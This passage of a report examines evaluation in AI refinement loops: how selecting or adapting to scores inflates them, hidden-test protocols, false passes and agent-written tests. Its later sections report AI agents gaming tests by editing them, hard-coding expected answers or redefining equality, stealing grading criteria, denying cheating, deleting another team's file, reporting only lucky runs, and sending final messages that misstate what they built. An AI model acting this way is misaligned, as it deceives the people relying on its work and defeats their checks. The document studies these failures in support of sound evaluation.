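The conditions fit the cases fairly well, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient. The Navier–Stokes run succeeded at great expense and perhaps without fine-grained feedback. *AutoLab* met all four conditions, but many models still made little progress. All the cases had headroom, so we can't tell from them how much that condition matters.

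Having the right idea wasn't enough in Epoch AI's test either. Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial version of the paper's method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several negative experiments. Weaker models in the training contest made a similar mistake, rejecting whole families of ideas after a single poor run or a crash caused by their own bugs. A loop that permanently discards every change that fails its first trial could lose its best idea in the same way. The strongest models retested rejected ideas after the rest of the training method had changed, and one retest saved 31 steps.

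## Choosing the best score from many attempts

In Epoch AI's test, Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the lucky ones. A loop that returns its highest-scoring attempt can inflate its score in the same way without anyone intending it. Every score contains some luck, because an attempt happens to suit some test questions better than others, so the highest-scoring attempt tends to be a lucky one. This effect, overfitting by selection, makes the top score overstate true quality even when every score is reported honestly.

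Suppose a loop produces 100 candidate programs, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on 500 questions. The typical error in a single score, called its standard error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

A candidate picked at random will score 80% on average. But if the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard errors above the average, or about 84.5%. On new questions, the candidate with that score will fall back to about 80%. The table shows how much the highest score overstates accuracy, on average, for other numbers of equally good candidates.

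| Candidates | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |

Each extra candidate inflates the best score by less than the one before, while halving the inflation takes four times as many questions. The inflation can also end a run too early. If the loop's target is 84%, at least one of the 100 candidates will reach it in nearly three out of four runs, even though none has a true accuracy above 80%.

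The loop can choose well even when the winning score is inflated. In this example, any choice would have been equally good. If the candidates' true accuracies also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the winner would score about 6.3 points above the average candidate. Half of that lead would come from higher true accuracy and the rest from luck, so the developer should still use the winner but expect its true accuracy to be about three points below its score.

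### Similar candidates share their luck

Successive versions of one program often fail on the same questions, so their scores are lucky or unlucky together. Only the questions on which two versions differ can make one look better than the other. Two independent candidates with 80% accuracy will differ on 32% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. If every pair differs on only 8%, the inflation from choosing among 100 falls by half, from 4.5 points to 2.2. (It is proportional to the square root of the share of questions on which they differ.)

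*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar predictions, and showed in theory and in experiments that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more times before its scores become unreliable. A new model can still be a real improvement, since two models that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points.

Similarity between candidates reduces the inflation only if they are all tested on the same questions. If each candidate gets its own random 500 questions, their sampling errors are independent, and the inflation is back to 4.5 points however similar the candidates are.

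Measured inflation can be quite small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against using test data to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each search, they tried 30 random configurations, then picked the one with the best score on a validation set and the one with the best score on the test set.

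Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs. The two methods tied in 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches, nearly always because they had picked the same configuration, but in only 13% of the MRPC searches. When the researchers tried the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 new images, those chosen on the test set had no clear advantage.

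The ranking of the models hardly changed, so Fregonara and colleagues argue that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it openly. That argument is reasonable for ranking models, but a loop that stops at a fixed target depends on the score itself. Their random searches also didn't use earlier scores, whereas a refinement loop uses each score to decide what to try next.

### When each score shapes the next attempt

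Adaptive reuse means testing repeatedly on the same data and letting each score influence the next attempt. It can cause much more overfitting than choosing the best attempt from a fixed list, because an agent can combine many changes that each scored well by luck into a single attempt.

Suppose an agent knows nothing about a test of 500 yes-or-no questions and submits 100 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 56%. The agent can do better if it reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question. This combined set will score about 64% on average, because each score gives a little information about the right answers and the vote combines it. The agent would still get only 50% on new questions.

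Machine-learning competitions face this problem because teams can submit many entries and see their position on a public leaderboard after each one. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that changes a team's score only when a new entry beats its previous best. They proved that the published scores remain accurate even when teams adapt to them. The method also withstood practical attacks and worked well on real entries from the competition website Kaggle.

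A rising bar protects the test because most later entries fail to clear it, and those failures reveal very little. Of the 100 random answer sets, only about five would set a new record. The agent would therefore learn much less than it did from being told whether each set scored above 50%, even though it gets one yes-or-no answer per entry in both cases.

### How little a research agent needs to know

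*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter version of the ladder on AI agents that do machine-learning research. It tells the agent only whether its latest model beat the best so far, whereas the original ladder publishes a rounded score.

They can limit the overfitting by counting the models that the agent could possibly have produced. With the training data and the agent's random choices held fixed, the agent's next model depends only on the feedback it has received. If there are M possible sequences of feedback, there are at most M possible final models. A single model chosen in advance is unlikely to score far from its true accuracy, and the chance that any of M models does so is at most M times as large. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of the final model is therefore within this margin of its true accuracy:

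√(ln(2M / δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of validation examples. Because M appears inside a logarithm, even an enormous M widens the margin only moderately. Suppose the agent may make up to 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence for the whole run, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The developer must set both limits before the run, because choosing them afterwards would invalidate the guarantee.

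The researchers ran Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, covering census and gene-expression tables, movie-review sentiment, two image-classification sets, image generation, language modelling and human-preference modelling. The agents could train on one part of the data and receive feedback from a second part, the validation set, but never saw the validation examples. The researchers held out a third part for testing.

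On all eight datasets, agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well on the held-out test as agents that received the full score. On the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the formula gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual difference between validation and held-out accuracy never exceeded 1.9 points and always stayed within the margin.

#### Handing over the method in 32 tokens

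A second experiment limited how much information could be passed on from the search. One agent searched for good models for up to several hundred rounds, using full numerical scores. Each time it set a new record, another agent summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from that summary and the training data, without the validation set or the first agent's code.

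Fresh agents rebuilt the first agent's models from a short summary. At 38 of the 41 records, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. The three failures were on the two image-classification sets, where the summary left out too much detail. Without a summary, the fresh agents only matched the first agent's starting result, so they weren't simply relying on what they already knew. The first agent's success probably didn't depend on quirks of the validation examples, since so short a summary could hardly have passed them on.

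In one example, the first agent made about 30 unusual choices in designing a language model. Versions rebuilt from summaries as short as 16 tokens performed equally well. Eight-token summaries left out the batch size and other important settings, and versions rebuilt from them performed much worse.

This is good evidence that the methods were simple, but the formal guarantee is weak. For a 32-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the formula gives a margin of about 20 percentage points. The guarantee also applies only to the rebuilt model. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that the counting argument fails if the language model memorised the validation data during its training.

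#### What changed when agents could read the examples

In a stress test, the researchers gave agents the validation examples with their answers and told them to maximise the validation score. The agents set 102 records, and at 38 of them the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The agents had trained directly on the validation data, for example by mixing it into the training set.

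Fresh agents with 128-token summaries couldn't reproduce those gains. Flagging the records whose results couldn't be reproduced caught all 38 overfitted ones, along with six of the other 64 by mistake. A developer could use this as a check when no held-out test is available, but would have to train the model again.

Access to the examples made a new kind of overfitting possible. The answers to 5,000 yes-or-no examples can hold up to 5,000 bits of information, and training can store much of that in a model. The one-bit ladder reveals only about 24 bits over 50 submissions with seven improvements.

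Agents with full scores also overfitted very little, which counting bits can't explain because hundreds of precise scores could reveal thousands of bits. Those agents apparently used the scores only to choose between ordinary methods, such as different optimisers, and the better method usually worked on new data too. The validation sets were also large. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, the standard error on 5,000 examples is only 0.3 points, so chance had little effect on the scores, but it can have a large effect in a loop with ten visible tests.

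The stress test changed both the agent's instructions and its access, and on some tasks it also used smaller validation sets or wrong labels. It therefore doesn't show what an agent would do if it saw only scores and was told to maximise the score at all costs. The random-answer example shows that such an agent could still overfit if it tried.

### Fixed tests in a 72-hour search

Longer searches have more chances to produce a lucky score, and earlier research agents seemed to get worse after many hours. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *AIRA2*. Their system has eight agents, each with its own graphics processor, that revise and combine programs from a shared population. They tested it on 30 Kaggle competitions and measured its average percentile among the human entrants.

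The researchers divided the labelled data for each competition into three parts and kept the division the same in every run:

- 80% for the agents to train on
- 10% for scoring programs during the search
- 10% for choosing the final program

The agents received only a score from the second part and nothing from the third, and never saw the answers in either. The competition's own test set was not used in the search. The table compares this design with three variants, all using Gemini 3.0 Pro. The standard errors are around four points.

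| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Eight agents that share nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

When the agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores, 48 more hours brought no improvement, whereas the system kept improving when the evaluation was fixed and hidden. The paper reports that hidden evaluation led by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, though the averages in its results table show slightly larger gaps (15.0 and 19.7).

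Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy and inconsistent evaluation and had little to do with overfitting to the validation data, which earlier work had blamed. Results on the competition's test kept rising even when the researchers chose programs by search score, whereas overfitting should eventually have made them fall. Choosing on the untouched third part made only a marginal difference, though it should have helped a lot if overfitting were the cause.

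An unreliable score can do lasting damage in a long search. A program that is tested on an easy split of the data, or has a bug that reports a perfect result, goes to the top of the population. Later agents build on it, and a better program with an accurate score can't displace it. If each program had a 1% chance of getting a falsely high score this way, a search through 100 programs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The researchers found a bug that gave perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search.

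The experiment supports Hambardzumyan and colleagues' conclusion that these agents weren't memorising the search data, though they expect that memorisation could become a problem when agents have more computing power. The experiment doesn't show which fault did the most harm, because hidden evaluation removed lucky divisions of the data, faulty scoring code and deliberate exaggeration all at once.

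#### Sharing results and diminishing returns

The eight agents that shared nothing improved quickly at first but levelled off after about nine hours. Their final results were close to what a single agent reached in 72 hours by building on its own earlier programs. These competitions therefore resemble the long EdgeBench tasks, where restarting wasted useful work. Better selection alone wouldn't have closed the gap, because the agents that shared nothing also had hidden evaluation.

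The full system's progress still slowed. The researchers fitted a curve for the average percentile P after t hours with N agents:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The logarithms are base 10, and g is the ratio of the score achieved to the score remaining. This ratio grows as a power of time in the EdgeBench curve, but here it grows with the logarithm of time, which is eventually slower. For eight agents, the formula predicts a percentile of 73.8 after 24 hours, 78.0 after 72 and 80.1 after 144, so the last three days would add only about two points.

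The curve explains 98% of the variation in the average scores it was fitted to. But the researchers chose a formula that approaches 100 with unlimited resources, so the fit can't show whether the real ceiling is lower. A better test was to predict the results of eight agents using the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the constant that multiplies N and refitted the other two constants to runs with one and two agents. Their predictions were typically off by 3.6 points.

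The formula also suggests that the best number of agents grows with the square root of the total computing time, so doubling the total means using about 1.4 times as many agents and running each about 1.4 times as long. For 96 GPU-hours, the best split is seven agents running for about 14 hours each. This applies to agents that share their results and may not hold for other systems.

### Picking the wrong attempt

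A loop can find an excellent program and then submit a worse one. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) measured this loss on 29 Kaggle competitions in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They compared the submission that had the best agent-reported validation score to the one that did best on the hidden test. All the methods in the table used the model GLM 5.2 for 24 hours, and the figures are average percentiles among human entrants.

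| Method | Chosen by validation score | Best on the hidden test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Revise the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Revise the best program | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance promising and little-explored programs | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Independent attempts found programs about as good as those from one long session, but choosing one of them at the end lost most of the benefit. The likely reason, which Brilliantov and colleagues propose but haven't tested, is that each independent attempt designed its own validation test, while a long session can use the same validation code throughout. With different tests, scores weren't comparable across attempts, and chance no longer raised or lowered the scores of similar programs together.

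Running three long sessions side by side had a similar drawback. On a smaller set of 14 competitions, the best available result rose from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen result rose only from 66.5 to 67.8. The gain after selection was about half as large as the gain available, and neither increase is statistically clear.

Even a perfect selector couldn't close these gaps completely. The "best on the hidden test" column reports the highest of several noisy scores, so luck inflates it too. There would be a gap even if all the submissions were equally good.

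*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the chosen program's validation and test scores. Six research agents, using GPT-5.4 as the model, worked on 18 machine-learning tasks three times each, with 100 experiments per run. The agents saw only validation results, and the benchmark tested the program with the best validation score once at the end.

On a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's measure, the agents improved test results by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. Their validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045, or 13% to 30% of the average gain. Some of this gap is probably overfitting by selection, but the gap also includes cases where a program did better on the test than in validation, because the benchmark counts differences in either direction.

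The agent with the smallest gap (0.025) used a complex tree search and gained 0.193 on average. A version of autoresearch, a much simpler method, had a larger gap (0.033) but gained almost as much (0.192). Across all 324 runs, Zou and colleagues found no significant relationship between the size of the gap and the final test result. A small gap is therefore a poor goal in itself, since a loop that never improves on its starting program would have no gap.

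### What the safeguards cost the search

Brilliantov and colleagues tried three ways to narrow the gap for independent attempts, each with 12 hours of running time. The first was a set of strict written rules for validation, and the second was a hidden validation set. In the third, every attempt started from a shared workspace with a simple working program and a sound validation test.

| Safeguard | Chosen by validation score | Best on the hidden test | Gap |
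|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Written rules | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden validation set | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared workspace | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared workspace more than halved the gap but produced the worst final choice, because the attempts were worse. Starting from the same program may have made them less varied. Written rules gave the best final choice and cost almost nothing, but the differences between the final choices are small enough to be due to chance.

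The hidden validation set brought no benefit here, while hidden evaluation improved results by 18 points in AIRA2. One reason may be that a false score does less harm when attempts are independent. It can lead to a wrong final choice, but no later attempt builds on it, whereas in a shared population it can misdirect days of work. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models and running times.

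**Coarser feedback.** The one-bit ladder did not measurably hurt results in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, but their agents could also read their training logs and set aside some of the training data for detailed tests of their own. Coarser feedback would probably hurt an agent more if the test were its only source of information. In the gravitational-wave task from EdgeBench, for instance, the largest improvement came after the agent saw a separate score for each part of its work.

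**Larger tests** make each score more reliable but leave less of the budget for new attempts. In *RoboPhD*, Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026) studied this trade-off with a budget of 1,500 evaluations, each a run of one program on one example. They used a version of autoresearch and also GEPA, which improves prompts and programs by analyzing their failures. The four tasks were abstract puzzles, cloud scheduling, database queries and questions about financial documents.

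Cutting the validation set from 200 examples to 100 improved the final test result in all eight comparisons. Accuracy on the three question-answering tasks rose by 1.0 to 9.1 points. The smaller set raised the standard error from about 3.5 points to 4.9 for a program with 60% accuracy, but it let GEPA check about 13 candidates instead of seven. With so few candidates, another attempt helped more than a more precise score. Precision should matter more once a loop has hundreds of candidates that differ only slightly.

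Borthwick and colleagues also built a system with no validation set. Each round tests three programs on a new random sample of 20 training examples and updates their chess-style ratings. Changing the sample each round makes it hard to overfit to particular examples, and testing all three programs on the same sample keeps the comparison fair.

Rounds this small are a poor way to pick the best program. In a simulation of three programs with true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, the best program had the top rating after 30 rounds of 20 examples only 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The system still beat both GEPA and autoresearch on three of the four tasks. Its selection method may have contributed little to these results, because a simpler version that compared two programs and kept the winner did about as well. Both versions also gave the model detailed comparisons of where the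 programs had failed.

AIRA2 set aside 10% of its labelled data for making the final choice, but gained very little over choosing by search score. Most of AIRA2's advantage came from making the search scores fixed and hidden. A separate set should help more when the search scores are noisy or the agents can manipulate them.

The set used for the final choice can't also give an unbiased estimate of quality. If a developer retests the top ten of the 100 equal candidates on 500 new questions and picks the new leader, its second score will still be about 2.8 points too high. Retesting only the original winner gives an estimate that is right on average, with a standard error of 1.8 points. This adds 500 evaluations to the 50,000 that the loop has already used, an increase of 1%.

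## Passing the tests without doing the job

Hidden scores and larger test sets protect a loop against lucky results, but an attempt can pass every visible test without luck and still not be what the user wanted. It may contain a fault that no visible test exposes, or leave out part of the request. The model may also have gamed the tests, which means deliberately passing them in a way it can tell the user didn't want.

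Suppose an online shop needs a module called `shipping.py` that both its website and its phone app can use. Shipping costs $5 for a parcel of up to 2 kg, plus $1 for each additional kilogram or part of one. The visible tests open the website's checkout page with parcels of 1, 2 and 4 kg and expect $5, $5 and $7. All three programs below pass.

The first has an untested fault. It charges $5.50 for a 2.5 kg parcel instead of $6:

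```python
# shipping.py
def cost(kg):
    return 5 + max(0, kg - 2)
```

The second gives the right price for every weight, but the calculation is in the website's own code. There is no `shipping.py`, so the phone app has nothing to call:

```python
# website.py
def checkout_page(kg):
    price = 5 + max(0, math.ceil(kg) - 2)
    return f"Shipping: ${price}"
```

The third stores the answers to the three tests and charges $5 for everything else, including a 20 kg parcel that should cost $23:

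```python
# shipping.py
def cost(kg):
    return {1: 5, 2: 5, 4: 7}.get(kg, 5)
```

| Evidence | Untested fault | Unmet request | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout page with new weights | Wrong for fractions above 2 kg | Right | Wrong for nearly everything above 2 kg |
| Calling `shipping.py` directly | Works, with the same fault | Fails, because the module doesn't exist | Works for the tested weights |
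| Reading the code | A general rule with a gap | A correct rule in the wrong place | The tests' own inputs and answers |

Hidden tests alone can't distinguish a program with a bug that the visible tests missed from one that games those tests, because both fail the hidden tests. The difference is whether the model could tell that its solution wasn't wanted, and the evidence for that is in the code and the model's written reasoning. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests they could easily read or edit, and held out up to ten further tests per problem. The held-out tests added very little to the detection of gaming, but a language model that read the agents' work was highly effective at detecting it in clear-cut cases.

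### Faults that no visible test exposes

*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) measured how often a repaired program passes its visible test but fails hidden ones. For each of 449 real software issues, one system wrote a fix and another wrote a test meant to fail on the old code and pass once the problem was fixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first fixes passed this test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the project's own hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the fixes that passed the visible test failed the hidden ones. Some of the rejected fixes may have been good, since the issues come from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit found hidden tests that reject working code.

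Claude then had up to 15 rounds of refinement to repair the 220 fixes that hadn't passed the visible tests. It got 22 more to pass, but 14 or 15 of these failed the hidden tests (the paper gives both figures). The loop also broke two fixes that had been correct. Overall, the number of issues solved rose by four.

About two thirds of the late passes were false, compared with about a fifth of the early ones. The calculation in the first section would predict this, because the loop ran only on the harder issues, where the first fix had failed. Across the whole set, the share of false passes rose from 21.8% to 25.5% with Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% with GPT-4o.

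Hiding the test's code from the model didn't prevent false passes. When Claude was told little more than that its fix had failed, eight of its 14 new passes were false. For GPT-4o, 11 of 16 were false. The share of changed lines that the visible test runs may be a better warning sign. The median was 100% for good fixes and below 80% for false passes, though the averages (95% and 90%) were much closer.

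In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in security. They gave five models 31 small Python tasks, each with a known security risk, such as a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. They split the tests by type of behaviour or attack, so the hidden tests used attacks that the visible ones didn't. Each loop allowed up to two revisions. Each row of the table covers 465 programs.

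| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of those, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| The request and all visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| The request, then full logs of the failures | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| The request, then a short description of selected failures | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

With either kind of feedback, 147 more programs passed the visible tests, nearly twice the net gain of 80 on the hidden tests. Showing the model the tests in advance also raised hidden success, by 19.3 percentage points on average, even though it produced the largest share of false passes. With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between methods is statistically significant.

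More rounds can't fix a fault that the visible tests don't catch. In one part of the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the visible tests in advance and wrote 55 programs that all passed them. The loop ended without revising any of them, and would have done so even with a budget of 100 revisions. Ten of the 55 failed the hidden tests, judging by the paper's results table, though the text gives the number as five.

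Removing the stopping rule wouldn't help much either. The grader returns the same result for a correct program as for one with an untested fault, so the model can't tell from the result which it has written. Further revision would therefore do little better than revision without feedback. In the shipping example, the model could test parcels of 1, 2 and 4 kg a thousand times without finding the error at 2.5 kg, which a single test at that weight would reveal.

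### Agents that strengthen the tests

If tests are missing, a developer could have an agent write more. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, using 20,375 submissions that had passed the official tests on AtCoder, a programming-contest website. For each of 106 problems, a coding agent received only the problem statement and one correct solution, and wrote tests to expose mistakes. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 589 accepted submissions that were wrong. Five agents together found 906, or 4.4% of the submissions.

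The agents' tests complemented the official tests but weren't better overall. On submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2% of the logic bugs, and the official tests caught 93.6%. The same number of random inputs caught about 11 percentage points fewer than the official tests.

Much of the work went into making sure the new tests didn't reject correct programs. The researchers took the expected output from eight accepted human solutions, resolved disagreements with slow but simple brute-force programs, and checked that every input followed the problem's rules. Codex's tests initially flagged 729 submissions. Of these, 125 turned out to be correct when the researchers consulted more solutions, and another 15 differed only by rounding. Across the five agents, the researchers also discarded 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs. A loop using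 the unchecked tests would have tried to fix many correct programs.

Contest problems suit this method because the rules are exact and correct solutions are available. Agents do much worse when they have only a description of what ordinary software should do. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, asked agents to write tests for 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects without seeing the implementation. The researchers then planted small faults in the code and checked whether each agent's test caught every fault that the developers' own test caught.

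The best combination of agent and model wrote a test that ran and passed on the real code for 82.8% of the requirements, but only 33.8% of its tests caught all the planted faults. With GPT-6 Sol, which cost 4.9 times as much to run, the figure was 31.3%. Nearly all the inadequate tests fell short where the requirement was vague about the starting conditions or the expected result. A developer may therefore gain more by clarifying the requirement than by paying for a stronger model to write the tests. Developers can also plant faults to find weak tests in any agent-written suite before the loop depends on them.

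### A perfect score for an unused library

More tests of the same kind won't help if they all leave the same part of the user's request unchecked. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied such a case at Microsoft. They asked GitHub's Copilot coding agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of components that other programs could use. The original was written in React and the new version had to use Angular, another framework for building web pages. The original code served as the specification, so there was little room for misunderstanding.

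The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading to sort it. The original passes all 222, so a correct copy would too. A browser can't open a library by itself, so the tests had to run on a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

The agent ran with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, three times per model in each of three conditions, for 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see each test's name and result, and its instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition dropped that warning and some other guidance. In all three, the agent was instructed to produce reusable parts and not "monolithic demos".

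The researchers also inspected four features in each run: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column counts the features that were missing from the library, or present there but unused because the demo page had its own copy.

| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run | Features missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 12 |
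| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 12 |
| Tests, with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 12 |
| Tests, with warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 of 12 |
| Tests, looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 4 of 12 |
| Tests, looser instructions | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 10 of 12 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries and wrote small tests of their own, which never operated the table as a user would. With the tests, all but one of the 12 runs scored almost perfectly, but in seven of the 12 at least one feature was missing from the library or unused. The one low score was 161, from a GPT-5.5 run in which the agent never used the tests and produced a sound library but no demo.

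To confirm that a feature in the library was unused, the researchers replaced its code with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. The score stayed the same for all 12 features they had classed as unused. As a control, they disabled three features that the demo did use, and the scores fell. In one pair of runs, Claude and GPT-5.5 had each scored 222 overall and passed all 29 resizing tests. With the library's resizing code disabled, Claude's version passed only 17 of the 29, while GPT-5.5's still passed all of them.

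The agents' final messages didn't reveal the problem. One GPT-5.5 run reported that it had delivered components for sorting, selection and resizing, and that all the tests passed. Its entire product was a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library at all. (The official score for that run was 221.)

Five of GPT-5.5's six runs with access to the tests had missing or unused features, compared with two of Claude's. The sample is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is more prone to this, since a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if the two models were equally prone. All of Claude's runs with access to the tests also lacked the file needed to publish the library and had fewer than ten files of their own tests, whereas every Claude run without access included the publishing file and at least ten test files.

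The comparison between conditions also has a weakness, because having to build a demo page may account for some of the effect. The agents needed a demo page to run the tests, and the misplaced code ended up there. None of the runs without tests delivered a demo that the researchers could score, so the researchers wrote one for each library. A condition that asked for a demo but supplied no tests would help show how much the demo requirement matters.

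Ma and colleagues distinguish this failure from test gaming because the tests were fair and the agents passed them by producing the right behaviour. The distinction isn't always clear, though. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew the tests covered less than the request. But the inaccurate final messages could also mean the agents didn't notice what was missing.

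The warning against treating the tests as the goal may have helped Claude, which left four features missing or unused without the warning and none with it. The warning didn't prevent the failure in GPT-5.5, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. A more dependable remedy is to turn the missing part of the request into a test. For the data table, that could mean disabling each library feature and requiring some tests to fail. For the shipping module, a test that calls `shipping.py` directly is enough. Extra rounds could then repair the fault, because it would make a test fail.

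### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Test gaming is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a program that passes may also do what was asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by changing the tests to contradict the written request. Some versions alter one expected answer, and others add a second test whose expected answer conflicts with the first's. The instructions were to follow the request, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions, so the ideal score is zero.

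They built 349 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from a set of harder contest-style problems. On the software issues with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tests. On those with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tests with an altered answer. More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy.

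The models used four methods:

- editing the tests
- recognising the tested input and returning the expected answer
- counting calls to a function, so that the same input gives different answers on the first and second call
- redefining what "equal" means

GPT-5 used the last method on a test that required one value to equal two different strings. It created an object that compares as equal to any string. On the contradictory software tests, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

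Some current models still cheat often. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, for example by trying to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

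The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios: 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

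These rates aren't comparable with ImpossibleBench's, because Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks and its definition of cheating is broader than test gaming. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate is encouraging, but a developer can't assume it will hold in a loop with a faulty test.

**Clearer instructions** can greatly reduce gaming, but not in every model or task. On contest problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording in ImpossibleBench cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The same wording cut o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. On the software issues, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

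Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and found that strict rules with a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more with an instruction than without one. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test system, so a rule against one shortcut may lead a model to another.

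**Restricting access to the tests** is more reliable. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate of passing impossible tests fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the models from editing them, but it didn't prevent the other three methods.

### Whether more rounds lead to more gaming

A model may be more likely to take a shortcut after several honest attempts have failed. Zhong and colleagues compared giving models one submission with giving them several, with feedback after each failure. On average across the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary software issues from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

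That increase is real but modest. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would bring the total to 98%. Evidently most models that followed the instructions at first went on following them. Extra rounds can also remain worthwhile if few of the tests are faulty. With contradictory tests on 10% of tasks, these figures imply about 2.7 extra passes on sound tests per 100 tasks and 0.5 extra cheats. (Some of the passes on sound tests may involve cheating too.)

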